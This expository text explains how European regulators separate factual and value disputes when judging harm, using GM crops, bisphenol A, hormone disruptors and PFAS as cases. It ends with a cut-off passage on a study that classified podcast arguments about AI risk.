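The law did not settle such questions. Directive 90/220, the EU's 1990 law on releasing GM organisms, required governments to avoid "adverse effects" on health and the environment but did not define the term. The chair of the environmental group on the EU's scientific committee for plants maintained that defining it was a purely scientific question. An official in the European Commission's environment department thought it also required legal and political judgment. The official was right, at least about the oilseed rape, because the answer depended on whether keeping herbicide out of groundwater mattered more than cheap weed control.

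### Compared with what?

Whether people see a change as harm also depends on the baseline they compare it with. Early safety claims for GM crops generally treated an undesirable effect as acceptable if it was no worse for the environment than the effects of the most chemical-intensive farming.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a GM field has 40 weeds per square metre in late summer, an intensively sprayed conventional field has 50, and an organic field has 200. The GM field has 20 percent fewer weeds than the conventional field and 80 percent fewer than the organic one. Two assessors can agree on all three counts and still report different effects. One compares the GM field with the conventional field and reports a small change, while the other compares it with the organic field and reports the loss of most of the field's wild plants.

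There is a good argument for comparing a GM crop with intensive farming. If most farmers would farm intensively without the crop, the effect of allowing it is the difference between the two. What farmers would otherwise do is a factual question. But a government may also be trying to change how they farm, as Austria was, and may judge a crop by whether it makes that change harder. Stirling complains that ordinary risk assessment often accepts a product if it is no worse than the worst practice regulators already tolerate. By that standard, regulators could approve one product after another without the countryside ever recovering from the damage already done.

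British regulators also treated farmland differently from the rest of the environment. On farmland, they accepted that herbicide-tolerant weeds might spread but did not count them as environmental harm. Elsewhere, they thought harm was implausible, because a tolerance gene gives a plant no advantage where nobody sprays herbicide. The first judgment was about values and the second about probability. The first applied to nearly two-thirds of the UK's land.

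### The Farm Scale Evaluations

By the late 1990s, Britain's own conservation agencies were challenging this division. They worried that broad-spectrum herbicides would clear fields so thoroughly that the countryside would become "green concrete", with little for wildlife to eat. The government responded by funding the Farm Scale Evaluations, a four-year programme of trials on working farms.

Researchers tested three spring-sown crops, beet, maize and oilseed rape, in about 60 fields each. They split each field in half. The farmer grew a conventional variety with the usual weed control on one half, and a GM variety with a broad-spectrum herbicide on the other. Because the halves shared the same soil, weather and farmer, differences between them probably came from the crop and its herbicide. The researchers counted the weeds, the seeds they shed, the seeds left in the soil, and many kinds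 of insects and other small animals.

The choice of conventional fields was controversial. According to *GM crops on trial* (Levidow and Carr, 2007), conservation groups wanted to include some farms that used relatively little herbicide, which would make the comparison more demanding for the GM crops. The designers agreed and included less intensive farms. But each GM crop was still compared with some form of conventional farming, so the trials could not satisfy people whose baseline was organic farming.

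The researchers published the results in October 2003. The table gives the findings for weeds on the GM half of the field, relative to the conventional half.

| Measure | Beet and spring oilseed rape | Maize |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of weeds late in the season | One-third to one-sixth as much | 82 percent more |
| Seeds shed by weeds | One-third to one-sixth as many | 87 percent more |
| Weed seeds in the soil afterwards | About 20 percent fewer | No detectable difference |

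The researchers also found fewer butterflies in the GM beet and rape and fewer bees in the GM beet. But springtails, tiny animals that feed on decaying plants, were more common on the GM halves of all three crops, probably because the herbicide left more dead weeds for them to eat.

Farmers normally benefit from having fewer weeds, and clean fields were a selling point of the technology. An assessor who calls the same result a harm has to make three further claims. The first is that fewer weeds produce fewer seeds and support fewer insects. The second is that there may then be fewer farmland birds, since many of them eat those seeds and insects. The third is that a loss of birds, or of the weeds and insects themselves, is bad enough to count against the crop. The 2003 results directly supported the first claim. The second was an inference that further research could test, but research could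 not establish the third.

The Scottish Crop Research Institute (SCRI) concluded that the technology would let broad-spectrum herbicides reach the last common refuge for wild plants within fields. In beet and spring oilseed rape, it expected this to speed up the decline of farmland biodiversity. That decline was already a political concern in Britain, where the government had set a target of reversing the fall in farmland bird numbers, so officials had a reason to treat a shortage of weeds as more than a farming matter. There was no such target for springtails, but an assessor who simply added up small animals might have counted them as making up for some of the missing butterflies.

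The industry replied that the herbicide, not the genetic modification, had caused the difference, and that farmers could adjust their spraying to help wildlife. The first point is correct, because the trials tested the crop and its herbicide together. But farmers would buy the crop in order to use the herbicide, so it made sense to assess them as a package. Whether farmers would really spray less thoroughly to help wildlife is a question about behaviour, and the UK's advisory committee wanted evidence. It would not support commercial approval of the oilseed rape unless companies showed how farmers could manage the sprays to minimise harm.

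Maize raised a different baseline problem. The conventional halves did badly partly because many farmers had sprayed them with atrazine, a herbicide that the EU was about to ban, so environmental groups called the comparison invalid. This was a factual dispute about what farmers would use instead of atrazine and how many weeds would survive the replacement. The trial researchers later reanalysed the maize results and estimated that the ban would reduce the GM crop's advantage but not eliminate it.

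The government decided to approve the maize on condition that farmers managed it as in the trials, or in another way shown to avoid adverse effects, and that further trials compared it with whatever replaced atrazine. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew its application, saying that the open-ended conditions made a five-year-old variety uneconomic. Government lawyers had also found no clear basis in EU law for requiring a particular herbicide regime, so officials dropped the condition on how farmers managed the maize, even though they had relied on the trials in deciding to approve it.

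### Disputes that evidence could settle

The dispute over gene flow, the movement of genes from a crop into other plants, was about probability. In a three-year British study that simulated farm conditions, researchers found no hybrids between GM oilseed rape and its weedy relatives, but field trials in some other countries produced many fertile ones. With one weed in Denmark and another in France, the first generation of hybrids was less fit than either parent, but when researchers crossed these hybrids with the weed again, fertility rose towards that of the weed. Part of the disagreement arose because weeds differ from region to region, even within a species.

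Other experiments showed that the crops were harder to contain than had been assumed. Viable pollen travelled up to two kilometres. Oilseed rape growing wild outside fields constantly exchanged pollen and seed with stray plants inside them, so the tolerance gene could move out of a field and back. When plants tolerant to different herbicides were grown close together, some of their offspring tolerated two.

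Such findings mattered to a decision only if the government counted tolerant weeds as harm. In November 1997, France delayed signing the approval it had originally supported, citing new information about crossing with weeds. By then public protest had grown and the environment ministry had gained influence over the decision. Levidow argues that the government had also implicitly broadened its definition of environmental harm to include tolerant weeds. The broader definition gave it a reason to care how often the crossing happened.

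Allergies were a clearer case, because everybody agrees that a severe allergic reaction is a harm. In the 1990s, scientists studied a soybean with a Brazil-nut gene added to make it more nutritious as animal feed. Antibodies from people with Brazil-nut allergies reacted to the gene's protein, and the developer abandoned the soybean. The test settled the matter because nobody disputed what a positive result would mean. Experts can still disagree about how well laboratory tests predict reactions to proteins with no known history of causing allergies, but that is also a dispute about probability.

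Levidow himself doubts that facts and values can be separated so neatly. British officials had made the agriculture ministry responsible for stray oilseed rape inside fields and the environment ministry responsible for wild oilseed rape outside them, and each ministry funded its own research. For years they assumed that the two populations were separate without testing this. The division between farming and nature had therefore affected which facts people knew. He concludes that conflicts over values made scientific uncertainty more important, rather than the reverse, as people usually assume.

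His evidence supports this conclusion, so regulators should ask which studies nobody has done and why. But researchers could correct the mistake once they looked for it. They measured how the plants moved between field and roadside, and both sides could use the results.

### A longer list of effects

In 1999, as protest grew, many EU governments said they would not consider more GM crops until the rules changed. The EU replaced the 1990 law with Directive 2001/18/EC, which is still the basis of its environmental rules for GM organisms. According to InforMEA's *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a summary on a UN-backed environmental law website, each assessment must consider direct, indirect, immediate, delayed and cumulative long-term effects. Levidow and Carr add that the new law covered changes in how farmers manage a crop, such as a switch to broad-spectrum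 herbicides. Assessors could no longer leave out the loss of weeds on the grounds that the herbicide had caused it.

Even with a longer list, assessors still need to know how large an effect must be to count as harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tries to settle this with protection goals, which specify what people want to protect before anyone estimates the risk to it. "Protect biodiversity" is too vague to test. Under EFSA's approach, a usable goal specifies a living thing or group, the feature that matters, how much change is tolerable, and over what area and period. A hypothetical goal is that butterfly numbers in an arable region should not fall by more than 10 percent for longer than two years. Scientists can then design a study to test whether a crop would cause a larger fall.

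If the British government had set goals like this before the Farm Scale Evaluations, people would at least have known what the results would mean. Somebody still has to choose butterflies over springtails and 10 percent over 5. EFSA proposes options and leaves the final choice to officials who answer to the public. But in its guidance on GM plants, it asks applicants to propose the limits beyond which a measured effect becomes a concern, which gives companies influence over how harm is defined for their own products. However, a limit that a company has written down is easier to challenge than an unstated one.

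Protection goals also don't cover whether a crop is worth having. Stirling observed in 2003 that all sides in Europe found risk assessment too narrow. Companies expected GM crops to benefit developing countries and wanted regulators to consider this, while environmental and consumer groups complained that developers had to justify so little.

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 makes such questions part of the decision. Its purpose is to ensure that people make and use GM organisms in an ethical and socially acceptable way, in keeping with sustainable development and without harm to health or the environment. When officials decide whether to permit a release, they must give considerable weight to its benefit to society and its contribution to sustainable development, so they can reject a crop they consider safe. The act does not provide a scale for weighing these factors, so officials still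 need to explain what they mean by a social benefit and how much is enough.

### The trade dispute

Exporting countries saw Europe's caution as a trade barrier. In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze on approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO), along with national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. WTO rules on food safety and on animal and plant health generally require a country to base its restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. This is meant to stop governments from inventing dangers to keep out foreign goods.

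In 2006 the WTO panel ruled largely for the exporters. It found that the EU had caused undue delay by freezing approvals between 1999 and 2003. It also ruled against nine bans by six countries, including Austria and France, because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The EU's own scientific committees had reviewed the crops and found no grounds for the bans. The panel did not decide whether GM products in general were safe.

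The case supports the objection that governments can use values to override science or to protect their own producers. A minister who wants to help local maize growers has a motive to express concern about harm to butterflies. Some European farmers were open about their economic interests. Levidow and Carr report that small-scale farmers in Italy opposed GM crops as a threat to local speciality products, and that a leading French farmers' group emphasised livelihoods more than environmental risk. People may disagree about whether a ban on such grounds is protectionism or the protection of a way of life.

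Protectionism cannot be the whole explanation. Several companies seeking approvals were European, and the industry complained that the 1990 rules disadvantaged European biotechnology. Austria and Denmark had raised objections about herbicide and farming practices years before the trade case. The bans were legally weak partly because EU rules at the time required governments to justify them by citing risks to health or the environment. A government whose real objection was to intensive farming had to present it as a finding about safety, and the panel could then ask for evidence.

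Stirling answers the charge of overriding "sound science" by pointing out that risk assessors also make value judgments, for example when they set the level of protection or weigh one harm against another. The conclusion of the British oilseed rape assessment depended on judging more herbicide to be an acceptable remedy. But Stirling's reply does not show that any particular ban is sincere. A better test is whether the government applies the same standard to its own farmers. If it restricts a GM maize because of lost weeds but lets farmers spray conventional maize with a herbicide that kills more weeds, concern for weeds does not explain the policy.

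### Reasons other than safety

The EU later let national governments keep a GM crop out of their fields without claiming that it was unsafe. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), a government can ask the applicant to exclude its territory before the crop is approved, and it need not give a reason. After approval, it can restrict or ban cultivation for reasons that include agricultural policy, land use, town planning and socio-economic impacts, according to the European Parliament's summary. Such a ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and its reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of the risks to health and the environment.

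This lets a government accept the EU's probability estimates and still refuse the crop. Denmark could argue that a herbicide-dependent crop did not fit its agricultural policy, without having to argue that herbicide-tolerant weeds were more likely than EFSA thought.

The first route has proved easier. By October 2015, 19 countries had asked for exclusions covering all or part of their territory, and because the companies did not refuse, no government had to defend its request. This settled the practical dispute with little argument, but it also left little evidence of whether a government was protecting the landscape, small farmers or its own political interests.

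### The rules on new genomic techniques

An EU law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, deals with plants that breeders alter by newer methods such as gene editing, without adding genes from species that could not cross with them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the existing GM rules.

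The law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from the GM rules. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, though with some flexibility. Verifying how many changes a plant has is a factual task, but the decision to exempt it uses the risks of conventional breeding as the baseline for what society already accepts.

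Lawmakers excluded plants from category 1 if breeders had altered them to tolerate a herbicide or to produce a known insecticidal substance, however small the genetic change. The Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) explains that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", with possible harm to health and the environment. Three decades earlier, Britain had classed similar weeds as an agricultural problem. The Council's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) presents the exclusions as sustainability criteria, separate from the test of whether a plant is equivalent to a conventional one. Parliament had wanted the exclusion for herbicide tolerance, and the Council accepted it as part of a compromise.

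This law separates the two questions more clearly than the 1990 law did, but its exclusion is not consistent. If resistant weeds are a problem regardless of breeding technique, a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop should raise the same concern, but the law does not cover such crops. A defender could answer that lawmakers were writing rules for new techniques and did not have to reform all of plant breeding at once.

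Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. For category 1, the Council's reason is that the techniques' compatibility with the principles of organic production needs "further consideration", which is a question about the purpose of organic farming rather than danger. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the Commission must later report on how producers and consumers perceive this ban, and must also monitor the new plants' effects on sustainability.

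National governments keep their right to refuse cultivation only for category 2 plants. The Council cites the diversity of farming systems and natural conditions across Europe as the reason for keeping it, but category 1 plants would enter the same farming systems. A government that objects to a category 1 plant over land use or its effect on small farms cannot use the 2015 opt-out, because the law treats the plant as conventional.

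## When does a chemical's effect count as harm?

The EU's 1990 law on GM crops required governments to avoid adverse effects but did not define them. Toxicologists call a biological change adverse only if they judge it to be harmful. Under the World Health Organization's 2009 definition, which EFSA uses, a change in an animal's body, growth or reproduction is adverse if it impairs the animal's ability to function, weakens its capacity to cope with further stress, or makes it more susceptible to other influences.

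The definition can be hard to apply because bodies respond to almost everything. A vaccine and an autoimmune disease can both raise the number of certain immune cells, so a higher count alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. This problem was central to a dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2023 two public agencies in Europe set daily limits for BPA that differed by a factor of a thousand.

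### From a mouse to a daily limit

A tolerable daily intake is the amount of a chemical that people can consume every day of their lives without appreciable harm to their health. EFSA's expert panel based its current tolerable daily intake for BPA on an experiment in which researchers gave pregnant mice BPA in their drinking water and continued until the pups were three weeks old (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*). The researchers then measured the share of Th17 cells, white blood cells that promote inflammation, in the pups' spleens. In female pups, it rose from about 1.2 percent without BPA to 2.1 percent at the middle dose and 3.2 percent at the highest, according to Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, a critical review for the German Research Foundation.

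The table shows how the panel turned this result into a limit. Doses are in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Step | EFSA's answer for BPA | Estimate or value judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an effect | More Th17 cells in mice | Both |
| Judge whether it is adverse | Yes, because the cells play a part in inflammatory disease | Both |
| Choose how large a change matters | A 40 percent increase | Mostly a value judgment |
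| Find the dose that causes it | 530 | Mostly an estimate |
| Convert to a human dose | 8.2 | Estimate |
| Divide by safety factors | 50, for a limit of 0.2 | Both |

The panel chose 40 percent by looking at how much Th17 counts vary among healthy people. Researchers can measure that range, but treating a change beyond it as harm is a judgment. For kidney weight and sperm count, agencies have used a change of 10 percent. Once a figure is chosen, an analyst can find the dose statistically by fitting a curve to the results, reading off the dose that would produce that change, and taking the lower end of the confidence interval to be cautious.

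Mice and people break BPA down at different speeds, so the same dose does not lead to the same amount in the blood. The panel estimated that a person needs only 0.0155 times a mouse's dose to have an equivalent exposure. It then applied a safety factor of 2.5 for other differences between species, 10 for differences between people, and 2 for remaining uncertainty:

530 × 0.0155 / (2.5 × 10 × 2) ≈ 0.16, which the panel rounded to 0.2

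The panel members had estimated a 57 to 73 percent probability that doses below 8.2 nanograms caused some effect in animals that was relevant and adverse for humans. They added the factor of 2 to lower this probability to about 50 percent. A panel that wanted to be 95 percent sure would have needed a larger factor, and no experiment could have shown which level of confidence was right.

The 57 to 73 percent estimate also depends on a value judgment, because it covers only effects that the experts considered adverse. Lambré and colleagues report that the experts differed substantially over the immune effects. The average does not show whether the doubters distrusted the mouse data or did not think the change was harmful.

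### Why the limit fell so far

EFSA's previous limit, a temporary one from 2015, was 4,000 nanograms, 20,000 times higher. It came from a study in which BPA changed the weight of mice's kidneys. COT (2026), a statement by the British government's Committee on Toxicity, reports that EFSA started from a mouse dose of 8.96 million nanograms, equivalent to 609,000 in people, and divided the human figure by a safety factor of 150.

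Between the two calculations, the mouse dose fell by a factor of about 17,000 because EFSA moved from effects on kidneys to effects on immune cells. New data on how people process BPA lowered the limit by a further factor of about 4.4, while a cut in the total safety factor from 150 to 50 raised it threefold. Together these changes reduced the limit by a factor of about 25,000, or 20,000 after rounding. The limit fell mainly because EFSA had started to count a different effect, which appeared at far lower doses, and not because it had become more cautious about the same effect.

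### The disagreements

EU law requires agencies that cannot resolve a scientific disagreement to publish a joint account of it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has to consider BPA because traces can leak from packaging into medicines, objected to EFSA's draft. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also objected and published its own limit. The limits below are in nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

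| Body | Limit | Effect behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | 50,000 | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice |
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 (temporary) | Changed kidney weight in mice |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 | More Th17 cells in mice |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 | Lower sperm count in rats |
| EMA, 2023 | No new figure; opposed lowering the 2015 limit to 0.2 | None |

In the joint report, published as EMA (2023), the medicines agency accepted that BPA had increased Th17 cells in mice but denied that anybody had shown this to be harmful. EMA prefers to base limits on apical endpoints, which are outcomes such as asthma or infertility. A rise in Th17 cells is an intermediate endpoint, an earlier change that may or may not lead to disease. Both agencies accept intermediate endpoints in principle, but EMA wanted direct evidence that this one causes illness. EFSA thought it was enough that many studies,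 taken together, linked Th17 cells to diseases such as psoriasis and asthma.

The BfR doubted that the immune changes would cause illness in people at doses near EFSA's limit, and found flaws in the studies. It considered damage to male reproduction the most sensitive harm supported by good enough evidence, and based its own limit on two studies of sperm counts in rats. It combined probability distributions for the uncertainties instead of multiplying fixed safety factors. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that a limit of 200 nanograms would protect 99 percent of the population. The COT reviewed both assessments and sided with the BfR.

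### Is this a dispute about harm?

The agencies disagree mainly about cause and effect rather than about which outcomes are harmful, even though the joint report lists the definition of an adverse effect first among the points of disagreement. Everyone involved agrees that asthma, autoimmune disease and infertility are harms. If both agencies learned that a 40 percent rise in Th17 cells gave one extra person in a hundred asthma, each would call the rise adverse under its own rules. If they learned that the rise never led to illness, EFSA would have to stop treating the rise as adverse, because it too requires a causal link to disease.

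EFSA and EMA also disagree about how much proof to require, and here values do matter. EMA has more reason to worry about false alarms, because patients may lose a useful medicine if it wrongly condemns a packaging material. The COT notes that EMA weighs risks against benefits to patients. EFSA was setting a limit for what a whole population eats over a lifetime, without weighing benefits. The two agencies could give the same probability that Th17 cells cause disease and still treat the finding differently.

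One argument for acting on early signs is that doctors treat high blood pressure without waiting for a stroke. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a 2023 defence of EFSA's limit, supports the use of independent research on biological markers of chronic disease and finds that the weight of evidence clearly favours the 20,000-fold reduction. But long-term studies connect blood pressure with strokes, whereas the COT found no study that followed a rise in Th17 cells through to disease at a dose of BPA relevant to people. The comparison therefore supports using early markers in general, but not yet using a rise in Th17 cells as one.

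More research might not settle whether the reproductive effects count as harm. EMA points out that rodents can compensate when their sperm move less well, so a male may father as many young as before. But he has lost some of his reproductive reserve, and under the World Health Organization's definition, a weaker capacity to cope with stress can count as harm. Somebody who counts only infertility as harm would disagree, even after a perfect study had measured both the male's sperm and his offspring.

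### Study quality and extrapolation

The argument over Th17 cells affects the final limit less than its prominence suggests. Lambré and colleagues report that several other effects, on ovarian follicles, sperm movement and uric acid, appeared at doses no more than seven times higher than the Th17 effect did. If EFSA had dropped the immune finding and kept everything else, its limit would have risen to at most about 1.4 nanograms, still far below the BfR's 200. A critic who wants a limit of 200 must also reject the studies behind those other effects.

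EMA and the BfR did reject them, largely because of concerns about quality and relevance. The ovarian and sperm studies did not follow the standard design for testing fertility, and the ovarian study reported only follicle ratios, not individual counts. The BfR thought the uric acid studies were unsuitable for calculating a limit.

Leist and colleagues make similar criticisms of the Th17 experiment. They say the researchers had not shared their raw data, measured how much BPA reached the pups, or specified the animals' feed. Standard rodent feed often contains soy, which has compounds that act like oestrogen and can themselves affect Th17 cells. Leist and colleagues also object that nobody had independently confirmed the result. That criticism now looks weak, because EFSA cited newer studies with effects in the same dose range, and the COT, although it rejected EFSA's limit, found clear evidence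 that BPA increases Th17 cells.

Critics also cite CLARITY-BPA, a large American research programme that found no evidence of immune damage in rats at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme had not measured Th17 cells in mice. EMA answered that an effect found in one rodent but not another poorly predicts effects in people. Both replies are reasonable, and an experiment measuring both Th17 cells and disease in several species could resolve much of the disagreement. Leist and colleagues recommend giving agencies the power to commission such experiments, since most European regulators can only evaluate other people's studies.

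The BfR's choice of evidence is also open to question. According to the COT, the US Food and Drug Administration compared the two rat studies behind the German limit with two that found no effect on sperm, and judged that those two had stronger methods. The agency saw no reason to change its earlier view of BPA's safety.

Extrapolation to humans accounts for part of the thousandfold gap. EFSA's factor for converting a rat's dose is 0.1656, about 11 times its factor for mice. Applying EFSA's own method to the lower of the BfR's two starting doses, 26,000 nanograms, and leaving out the extra factor of 2, gives

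26,000 × 0.1656 / 25 ≈ 172

This is close to the 200 that the BfR reached by a different method. On this rough reconstruction, a factor of about 49 comes from the choice of effect and study, 11 from converting doses from rats instead of mice, and 2 from EFSA's extra caution. Together they multiply to about 1,000. The factor of 49 still reflects both what counts as adverse and which studies to trust.

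### What the choice of limit changed

Older estimates, based mostly on data from 2008 to 2012, put BPA intake from European diets at 100 to 400 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day for adults and 200 to 900 for children. All of these intakes were below the 2015 limit. Adults' intake was 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's new limit, but only half to twice the BfR's limit. Some children's intake was more than four times the BfR's limit.

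Better data on diets would therefore matter a great deal to somebody who accepts the BfR's limit, because exposure has probably fallen since those surveys, perhaps enough to bring everyone below 200 nanograms. For somebody who accepts EFSA's limit, exposure would have to have fallen at least 500-fold to bring even the adults with the lowest intake within it.

The EU banned bisphenol A in food-contact materials, including can coatings and reusable plastic bottles. The European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025) presents the ban as following EFSA's 2023 findings. The ban took effect on 20 January 2025 and, after an 18-month transition, has applied to most products since 20 July 2026. Some uses have longer transition periods or exceptions. The Commission did not need to resolve the whole scientific dispute to justify acting, because on the old figures some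 people exceeded even the BfR's limit. But exposure exceeded EFSA's limit by so much that a partial restriction became much harder to defend.

The ban also covers related chemicals that EU law classifies as causing mutations, cancer, reproductive harm or disruption of the hormone system, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *European Commission bans bisphenol A in food contact materials*. This part of the ban depends only on the classification, not on any daily limit.

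### Hormone disruptors

The EU adopted criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, in 2017 for biocides and 2018 for pesticides. To qualify, a chemical must alter how the hormone system works and thereby cause an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring. A pesticide that shifts a rat's thyroid hormones without any sign of injury does not qualify, nor does one that damages the thyroid only by poisoning its cells.

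The requirement for an adverse effect involves the same judgment as with BPA. The requirement for a hormonal mechanism matters because of what it suggests about probability, since a birth defect is no worse for having a hormonal cause. Hormones act in tiny amounts and guide development before birth, so many scientists worry that even low doses of these chemicals at the wrong moment could do lasting damage. Others think the chemicals have safe doses, as most poisons do.

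Regulators can accept a biologically plausible link between the hormonal change and the injury, which is less than the direct evidence that EMA wanted for Th17 cells. Some health scientists still consider the criteria too demanding, because proving both an injury and a mechanism can take years, during which people continue to be exposed. Industry groups consider the criteria too broad, because they do not account for potency, so a chemical that disrupts hormones only at very high doses can qualify as an endocrine disruptor, as can one that does so at low doses. EU law generally forbids a pesticide that qualifies unless people's exposure to it is negligible.

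In a 2015 ruling on delays to these criteria, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had to set them objectively, on scientific grounds and without regard to economic effects. This protects the criteria from lobbying over costs, but they still involve a value judgment because the definition includes the word "adverse".

### Persistence as a reason to act

PFAS are a group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals with extremely strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in products from rain jackets to medical implants. They, or the substances they turn into, last so long in the environment that people call them "forever chemicals". Researchers have linked a few of them to specific illnesses, but for most there is little or no evidence about whether they are toxic.

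A chemical's persistence might be a reason to act before harm is shown. Suppose a factory releases a tonne of a chemical every year for 50 years. If half of the chemical in the environment breaks down each year, the amount never rises much above 1.4 tonnes, and only about a kilogram remains ten years after the factory closes. If half takes 1,000 years to break down, about 49 tonnes are in the environment when the factory closes, and about 25 tonnes remain a thousand years later. If scientists discover in year 50 that the chemical is harmful, a ban will solve the problem quickly in the first case but can do little about the tonnes already released in the second.

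In this argument, persistence is a reason to expect more exposure and to fear surprises, as with CFCs and the ozone layer. Evidence that a particular PFAS was harmless would weaken the argument. Others object to persistence itself. They think it is wrong to leave a permanent contaminant in other people's water, even if it never makes anyone ill. Evidence of safety would not remove their objection, so two supporters of the same restriction may be making different claims about harm.

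EU law accepted part of this reasoning before the argument over PFAS. Regulators can list a chemical as a substance of very high concern if it is very persistent and accumulates strongly in living things, without showing that it is toxic. In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden went further and proposed restricting PFAS as a group. They argued that nobody could establish a safe level for such persistent chemicals, so regulators should treat emissions as a stand-in for risk and minimise them. The proposal includes time-limited exceptions for uses without good alternatives.

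Manufacturers answer that the group is too varied for a single rule. Fluoropolymers, solid plastics that include the coating on nonstick pans, have molecules too large to pass easily into cells, and their durability makes them useful in implants. Supporters of the restriction reply that factories can release other PFAS when they make these plastics, and that the waste must be disposed of. This part of the dispute is factual, and emissions data could help settle it.

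The European Chemicals Agency received more than 5,600 comments on the proposal, and the five countries revised it in 2025. The agency planned to finish its evaluation in 2026. The Commission must then draft a restriction and put it to a vote of national governments. A narrower measure took effect in August 2026. According to the trade news article *New EU packaging rules comes into force*, it restricts PFAS in food packaging such as pizza boxes and microwave popcorn bags.

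### The objection about exposure

Toxicologists distinguish hazard, a chemical's capacity to cause harm, from risk, which also depends on how much of it reaches people. Bleach is hazardous, but a sealed bottle on a high shelf poses little risk. EFSA's BPA limit is risk-based because the agency compares the limit with how much BPA people consume. The endocrine disruptor criteria and the case for restricting persistent chemicals are based largely on hazard.

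Critics say that hazard-based rules ignore exposure, which determines whether anyone gets hurt. Suppose one chemical causes birth defects but people receive only a millionth of the harmful dose, while another causes milder injuries at doses that many people receive. A strict hazard rule would ban the first chemical and could leave the second on sale. It could also push manufacturers towards substitutes that look safer only because nobody has tested them. The COT recounts that Dutch experts listed alternatives to BPA in 2016 but acknowledged that most lacked adequate toxicity data. The EU has since classified one common substitute, bisphenol S, for reproductive toxicity.

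Defenders of hazard rules reply that exposure estimates are often poor. The BPA figures were more than a decade old when EFSA used them, and regulators rarely know everything a chemical goes into. Exposure can also rise after approval, as a product becomes popular or a persistent chemical accumulates. If regulators wait for a reliable estimate, they may act too late. Hazard rules still take some account of probability, because scientists must judge how likely a chemical is to have the harmful property, and some rules make exceptions where exposure is negligible. The EU covered related bisphenols along with BPA to try to stop manufacturers from replacing one hazardous chemical with a close relative.

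The reply is convincing for a chemical in food packaging or one that will remain in rivers for centuries. It is much weaker for a chemical that workers use inside sealed equipment and then destroy, because exposure is easy to measure and control. A similar objection applies to AI companies' capability thresholds.

### Is the use essential?

Another way to decide about a hazardous chemical is to ask what people need it for. Governments did this in 1992 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A use counted as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternatives acceptable for health and the environment. Asthma inhalers with CFC propellants qualified, so patients could keep using them after most other uses of CFCs had ended.

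In April 2024 the European Commission published similar criteria for the most harmful chemicals. They are guidance and take effect only where lawmakers write them into specific rules. For PFAS, such a test might allow a seal in a heart implant and reject a coating that makes ski wax slide a little faster. Most people would agree with both decisions. A waterproof jacket is a harder case, because a cheaper coating without PFAS might be good enough for a commuter but not for a mountain rescuer.

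Engineers can test whether an alternative works, but whether society needs the product is a value judgment, which officials make openly instead of hiding it in a safety factor. The Montreal criteria include cultural and intellectual needs, so a government could argue that a chemical for restoring paintings is essential. A government could similarly ask whether society needs a particular use of AI. Companies have a motive to describe their products as necessary, and officials may have no better claim than consumers to know what a society can do without.

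Governments can also apply the test without settling how harmful the chemical is. Two governments could disagree about whether PFAS in a jacket will ever make anyone ill and still agree to ban that use, because neither thinks the jacket needs them. The exemptions for inhalers ended as manufacturers developed ones that worked without CFCs, and governments never had to change their minds about the value of treating asthma.

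## Are disputes about AI risk mostly about probabilities or about values?

When European agencies disagreed about BPA, the law required them to publish a joint explanation of why. No one has to do this in the argument over AI, so researchers have to reconstruct people's reasons from what they say in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does this for guests of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show on which AI researchers, executives and critics often talk for two or three hours. The study covers episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026), except for two that were unavailable.

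One classification divides the premises of an argument into five types. Factual premises describe the present or past, and forecasts describe the future. Causal premises link a cause to an effect, definitional premises set out what a term covers, and evaluative premises call something good or bad. Disagreements over facts, forecasts and causes are mostly probability disputes. Evaluative disagreements come closest to valuation disputes, though they also include disagreements about what people should do. Definitional disagreements can matter for harm too, for example when people disagree about what counts as a real friendship.

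Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, worked separately at each step, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, then extracted each conclusion with its premises and added any unstated premise the argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions, and for about three-quarters of them the speaker had left at least one premise unstated.

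Within each topic, the models paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two speakers had never met. They dropped a pair if one person could consistently hold both conclusions. In the remaining pairs, they looked for premises that contradicted each other and checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Koçak and colleagues call a contradiction that would not disappear a "root disagreement."

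The table shows the average percentage of root disagreements of each type. The figure in parentheses is that type's share of all premises in the paired arguments. If people disagreed about each type as often as they used it, the two figures should be about the same.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
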